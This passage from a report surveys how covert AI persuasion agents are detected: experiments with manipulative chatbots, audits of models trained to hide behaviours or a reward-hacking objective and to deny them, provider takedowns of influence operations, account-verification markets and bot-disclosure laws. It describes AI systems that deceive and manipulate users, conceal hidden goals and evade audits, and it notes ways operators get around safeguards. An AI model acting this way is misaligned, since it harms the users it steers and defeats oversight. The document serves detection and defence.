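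Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people hypothetical financial or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Some of the chatbots they consulted had a hidden incentive to promote a harmful option. In the emotional problems, people switched to a harmful option in about 42 percent of cases with the manipulative chatbots and 13 percent with a neutral one. Between 76 and 87 percent of participants still found the manipulative chatbots helpful.

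The table compares how many people noticed in these experiments and the two described earlier:

| What the chatbot secretly did | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|
| Steered shoppers to one of two products (2024) | 61% |
| Favoured liberal or conservative positions (2024) | 54% |
| Promoted a harmful financial option (2025) | 13–29%, without being asked |
| Promoted a harmful response to an emotional problem (2025) | 8–10%, without being asked |
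| Promoted sponsored books (2026) | 22% |
| Promoted sponsored books and concealed it (2026) | 15% |

Steering is easier to spot with only two products than in a catalogue of 5,495 books. Sabour and colleagues also counted only people who mentioned ulterior motives unprompted, so more may have been suspicious. The fall from 61 to 15 percent therefore does not show that people are getting worse at noticing. The newer bookshop experiment is probably the best guide to current systems, because it used five leading models released in 2025 and found no significant differences between them.

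People may notice even less when the bias comes through a writing tool. In *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (2024), Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues gave people biased suggestions as they wrote. Across two experiments with 2,582 participants, attitudes moved towards the AI's position, and most participants were unaware of the bias. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

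Noticing did not provide much protection either. Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference in influence between people who recognised the political bias and those who did not, though they warn the sample may have been too small to show one. Werner and colleagues found a weaker but still significant effect among those who noticed. Neither team could assign people at random to notice. Some may have become suspicious only because the chatbot pushed them especially hard, which would hide any protection noticing gave them.

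### What disclosure changes

Experiments on disclosure give clearer evidence about the effect of knowing that a chatbot is trying to persuade, because researchers can randomise who gets a warning. In the bookshop experiment, one group learned in advance that the chatbot would promote some books and saw a "Sponsored" label beside those books. They chose a sponsored book 55.5 percent of the time, compared with 61.2 percent without the warning and labels, a difference that was not statistically significant. Within the margin of error, the real reduction could be up to about 12 points, which would still be less than a third of the chatbot's effect.

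This result seems to conflict with the political experiment, in which disclosure halved the effect. The two groups may have learned different things. A label shows which book has a sponsor, but not how the chatbot will argue for it. The instructions that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed did show the method, and participants who saw them argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative. People may also resist pressure on their politics more than on their choice of book. No experiment has compared both kinds of disclosure in both settings.

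A covert operator will not publish its instructions, so any warning would have to come from someone else. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) suggests such warnings can work. In an experiment with 2,144 people, telling participants that ChatGPT was biased towards the opposing party made it less persuasive. But the chatbot was arguing against misconceptions, so the warning made people less willing to accept corrections. A platform that wrongly warned readers about an honest account could do the same harm, which makes false positives from the lean test more serious.

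### Audits of the model itself

Auditors can also examine a language model directly. In a 2025 auditing game, Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit known flaws in the program that scored its answers during training, and not to reveal this objective. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that success relied heavily on access to samples of the training data, and that the team without this access failed.

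Sheshadri and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale with 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to deny it. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator examined each model and made up to ten guesses about what it was hiding. Its success depended on its access:

- With ordinary chat, including the ability to write the model's standing instructions, a guess was right in 35.5 percent of runs.
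- With control over the raw text that the model continues, and a second model to generate many test prompts, the rate rose to between 52 and 58 percent. This access lets an auditor write the start of the model's reply or have the model write the user's side of the conversation.
- With tools that read or alter the model's internal activity, which require the model's weights, the investigator did better than with chat on some models and worse on others. None of these tools matched the best methods that worked from text alone.

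These rates may be too optimistic, because the investigator had ten guesses and the researchers had trained a distinct behaviour into each model. All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so the rates also do not measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag a model without one.

Some behaviours appeared only with particular people. One set of models gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely discovered this by chatting with the models. When it had them write the user's side of the conversation, they produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and for some of these models it found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. A persuasion agent that tailored its goal to certain readers would be similarly hard for anyone outside that group to expose.

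Knowing whom a model serves also helps auditors detect a hidden goal. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that questioning models from outside revealed no secret loyalty unless the auditor already knew whom the model served, and even then it revealed little. Checking the training data worked better.

Someone who meets a suspect account on a forum has even less access than the investigator with ordinary chat. They can reply to the account, but they cannot set its instructions or rerun the same conversation. An audit of the underlying model might not help either, because an operator can write a goal into the instructions, as in all the chatbot experiments above, instead of training it into the model. The same model will then behave normally for other customers. Anyone who can read those instructions may not need a statistical test to find the goal.

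## Evidence from outside the posts: model providers, account sellers and identity checks

Three kinds of evidence don't depend on how an agent writes or behaves. The companies that run commercial language models can read the instructions an operator gives the model. The operator also has to get its accounts from somewhere, and a platform can ask whoever opens an account to prove who or what they are.

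### How a model provider traces an operation

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that the company banned. One group wrote comments and images blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. The users wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese, asked for comments in the voices of ordinary Americans, and connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location. Each of these habits could be innocent, but the users also uploaded a report on how to influence public opinion and how to set up accounts that platforms would not detect. OpenAI concluded that they probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients.

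These users also wrote and edited their work reports with ChatGPT. One report set out a plan for Facebook that included personas with believable daily lives, backup accounts, and separate activity for each account so that Facebook would not notice the coordination. OpenAI could read this plan, while Facebook could see only its results.

A provider can also search public platforms for the exact text that its model wrote. In a Russian case from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a user requested seven tweets in one prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six X accounts. The match showed that all six tweets came from the same prompt, whereas an AI-text detector could at best have shown that a model probably wrote each one. OpenAI could not confirm how the tweets had reached the six accounts.

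Investigators can start from the matched accounts and look for others that act with them. The second Chinese group wrote about American tariffs and technology. Some X accounts that spread its posts also falsely claimed that ChatGPT had exposed their data, although OpenAI's models had apparently not written those claims. Accounts that spread the group's posts and accounts that made the false claims quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours of each other. All the accounts that quoted it were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers, so OpenAI judged that they probably belonged to one network. X appears to have suspended them independently.

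Model providers receive leads from other companies and share their own. OpenAI's investigation of a user who wrote for fake African news outlets began with a lead from Meta, which removed the outlets' Facebook pages. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes about 70 news sites that looked independent but shared one hosting set-up, which let the company trace them to a single customer. Anthropic published the identifier the sites had in common so that others could search for it.

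A provider's records are the most direct evidence covered so far of whether an account deceptively pursues a goal. One user in the tariff group called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated commenters, and told ChatGPT to write content that would benefit China. Analysis of the posts alone could not have shown this as clearly.

### What a provider cannot see

A provider can no longer see an operation when the operator switches to another tool. In October 2025, a user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who was soon to become Japan's prime minister. The model refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI then found one of the report's hashtags on several platforms, in posts that its models had apparently not written. If the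 user had not returned with the report, OpenAI would have known only about the plan its model had refused to support.

According to the same user's reports, teams in one Chinese province had experimented with running the open-weight models DeepSeek and Qwen themselves, which would leave no record with a provider. OpenAI could not confirm these experiments. Developers can also alter such models. American officials said the developers behind the agent campaigns reported in September 2026 had modified theirs to evade safeguards, according to The Jerusalem Post.

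Even a complete record of a conversation may not show what happened next. OpenAI watched another group draft emails that resembled a foreign intelligence service's recruitment attempts, but could not determine whether anyone sent them. Operators may also exaggerate their results. Anthropic found a commercial platform that ran about 1,000 fake X accounts aimed at Malaysian voters. The platform's dashboard showed views and likes in the millions for one official, but Anthropic could not verify the figures, which came from the operator's own software.

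Some operations use a model for only a small part of their work. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes a fake research centre that Russian operatives ran in Latin America. Its local staff apparently did not know who employed them and did much of its published research themselves. Classifying that research as human-written would have been correct for an AI-text detector.

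Outsiders cannot check most of this. They can confirm that a post exists and when its account was created, but they cannot see the prompts that connect it to a ChatGPT user. They have to trust OpenAI's attribution, including in a case where the operators were attacking OpenAI. The company does acknowledge limits, such as being unable to establish which institution the tariff group belonged to. But it does not state in its two reports how many suspicious users it investigated and cleared, so outsiders cannot calculate a false positive rate. An independent auditor could estimate one from a sample of the records that included cases the company dropped.

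Banned users can also return. One operator of a fake-news business in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Iranian users, whom Anthropic blocks by location, registered with VPNs and foreign phone numbers. Such numbers are easy to buy, and the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index's *Methodology* lists OpenAI among the services for which sellers offer phone verification.

### What a fake account costs

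Most platforms text a code to the phone number of anyone who opens an account. Sellers get around this with "farms" of thousands of SIM cards and virtual numbers. A customer pays to use one number, and the seller passes on the code. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), published in *Science*, uses the Cambridge index to track the daily price of this service for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries.

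The index weights each price by the number of verifications on offer:

average price = Σ pᵢqᵢ / Σ qᵢ

Here pᵢ is the price of offer i and qᵢ is its stock. If one seller has 9,000 verifications at 10 cents and another has 1,000 at 60 cents, the average is 15 cents. The table gives averages from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The country figures cover the year to July 2025.

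| Country, across platforms | Price | Platform, across countries | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | X, Instagram | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 | Meta (listed apart from Instagram) | $0.08 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification. They also found that, for verifying fake American Facebook accounts, one large seller's phone numbers worked 21 percent of the time and another's more than 90 percent. Much of the difference came from virtual numbers, which platforms have learned to recognise, whereas a number from a physical SIM card looks like an ordinary customer's. If a verification costs 10 cents and the buyer also pays for failures, each success costs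 about 48 cents at the lower rate and 11 cents at the higher one.

Verification prices also rose in the 30 days before 61 national elections, by an average of 12 percent for Telegram and 15 percent for WhatsApp. The researchers found no such link for platforms such as Facebook and Instagram. Their explanation is that Telegram and WhatsApp users can see the country of a phone number, so an operator needs local numbers, while a Facebook account registered in Russia can post about an American election without most readers noticing. The rise suggests demand from influence operations, but scammers and ordinary marketers could also be more active before elections.

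These prices cover only phone verification. An operator may also have to pay for a separate internet connection, a believable history, and replacements for accounts that the platform removes. Still, phone verification is a very small expense for a persuasion campaign. Verifying the 34 accounts that the r/ChangeMyView researchers used would cost about $9 at the average American price and about $168 at the Japanese price. A spammer who needs 100,000 accounts would pay $26,000 at the American price and $493,000 at the Japanese price. Higher account prices would therefore deter mass operations far more than an agent that needs only a few dozen accounts.

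Regulation in one country can also move the trade elsewhere. Russia banned registration by third parties, and by September 2025 sellers had stopped offering Russian numbers. Sellers based in Russia continued to sell numbers from other countries. In April 2025 the United Kingdom became the first European country to pass a law against SIM farms. The index could show whether British prices rise once the law takes effect.

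Prices show how hard accounts are to obtain, but they do not identify which accounts are fake. Investigators can find that out by buying accounts from sellers. In *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues bought Twitter accounts from 27 sellers over ten months and used them to train a classifier that recognised how each seller registered accounts. The classifier found several million more, and Twitter disabled 95 percent of them. Such purchases provide reliable labels for accounts that a seller made in bulk, but not for accounts that an operator opened by hand or stole.

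### Phone checks, country labels and proof of personhood

A phone check shows only that someone had access to a number. Platforms can ask for more, or show readers more of what they already know. In November 2025, X began to display the country or region where an account is based. Facebook already showed where the managers of some pages were located, and OpenAI's investigators used this information in early 2026 to examine six pages that posed as Argentine news outlets while promoting the cause of an alleged Russian cult leader. Four of them displayed their managers' locations, which were in Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay.

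A location that contradicts the persona is useful evidence, but an honest emigrant or traveller can produce the same mismatch. Operators can also avoid the mismatch. The Cambridge researchers support country labels but note that many sellers offer ways around them. A label would not help against a domestic client, such as the gas company that secretly opposes a wind farm in its own country.

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood Credentials*, propose a stronger check that proves someone is a person without revealing who. It would work in three steps:

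1. An issuer, such as a government, confirms that an applicant is a real person who does not already hold one of its credentials. It might do so in person or from an existing identity document.
2. The applicant's phone stores a secret that belongs to the credential.
3. When a platform asks, the phone produces a cryptographic proof that it holds a valid credential, together with a pseudonym for that platform only.

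One way to create the pseudonym is

pseudonym = H(secret, platform)

where H is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The same person always gets the same pseudonym on Reddit, so Reddit can limit how many accounts that person opens. The pseudonym on X is different, and nobody can connect the two from the credential, even if the issuer and both platforms share their records.

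The proposal relies on software being unable to appear in person before an issuer or break modern cryptography. Credentials limit the number of accounts that one operator can run without recruiting other people. A person can still obtain a credential and let an agent write every post, so a credential does not establish that an account is free of automation. Nor does it reveal the account's goal.

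| Check | What it establishes | How an operator gets around it |
|---|---|---|
| Phone code | Access to a phone number | Buys a verification, often for about 10 cents |
| Country label | Where the account appears to be based | Routes its connection through the country it claims |
| Personhood credential | A real person obtained the credential | Recruits people, or rents or steals their credentials |

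### Objections to personhood credentials

One privacy objection is that an issuer could build a record of what people do online if it learned where they used their credentials. The cryptography prevents this, but a platform could still identify someone from their device, connection or writing. The limit on accounts might also stop a dissident from opening one account under her own name and another for criticising the government.

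Some people would have trouble getting a credential because they lack documents, a smartphone or trust in the issuer. A government could also refuse to issue one to its critics. Adler and colleagues propose having several issuers that use different methods, and keeping other ways of using a service open. But each additional issuer weakens the limit. If three issuers each gave everyone one credential, and a platform accepted all of them, an operator could open 34 accounts with the help of 12 people.

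For persuasion agents, the most important objection is that people could rent out their credentials. Issuers could make credentials expire or require a fresh check of the holder's face. A platform could also permanently ban a misused credential, so that the person who rented it out would lose access to that platform. That would deter someone who uses the platform, but not someone who has never wanted an account there. If credentials rented for $20 each, 34 would cost $680 and 100,000 would cost $2 million. As with phone numbers, the price would be a serious obstacle only for a mass operation.

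By late 2026, platforms had mostly adopted the weaker checks. Phone codes are standard, and X has country labels, but none of the largest social networks requires a personhood credential for every account. The best-known attempt at one is World ID, which the company Tools for Humanity issues after scanning a person's irises. Regulators in Spain and Kenya halted the scans over privacy before Tinder began a trial of World ID in Japan in 2025. After the r/ChangeMyView experiment, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, wrote that Reddit would need to know whether users were human but did not want to know their names, which is close to what Adler and colleagues propose.

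### Laws that require bots to identify themselves

Some governments have instead required bots, or the companies that provide them, to disclose that the bots are automated. A California law in force since 1 July 2019 forbids using a bot to mislead a person in the state about the bot's artificial identity. The law applies only if the purpose is to deceive that person about the content of a message in order to sell something or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses that the account is a bot is not liable.

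California's bot law has wide gaps. It defines a bot as an account where all or substantially all of the actions or posts are not the result of a person, so an operator who edits an agent's drafts could argue that the law does not apply. It probably also excludes an agent that tries to change someone's opinion of immigration without seeking to influence an election or a sale. The law covers only large platforms and does not require them to look for bots. State prosecutors can seek up to $2,500 per violation under California's unfair competition law, but no enforcement case was widely reported in the bot law's first five years.

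Article 50 of the EU's AI Act is broader, because it requires disclosure whether or not a sale or a vote is involved. The duty falls on providers, but an operator can count as a provider if it builds an agent from an open-weight model and puts it into service under its own name. The Act's exemption for open-source systems does not cover Article 50. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities handle most enforcement, and by December 2026 the article had applied for only four months.

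A duty to disclose works by itself only on operators who are willing to obey it. Suppose 100 of a forum's 10,000 accounts are bots, and a new law leads 80 of them to label themselves. The chance that an unlabelled account is a bot then falls from 1 percent to 0.2 percent. This gives readers good reason to trust unlabelled accounts more, which benefits the 20 bots that broke the law.

The size of the fine matters little if operators do not expect to be caught. If a California court counted each of 34 covert accounts as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $85,000. With a 1 percent chance of being caught, the expected penalty would be $850, and it would be lower for a foreign operator who might never pay the fine.

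Enforcement also requires stronger proof than a takedown does. A platform can suspend an account because its phone number came from a SIM farm, but a California prosecutor would have to show that someone used a bot and intended to mislead people with it. A high score from a text or behaviour detector is weak evidence of intent. Instructions telling a model to pose as an American voter would be much better evidence, but prosecutors could get them from a provider only if the operator had used a commercial model.
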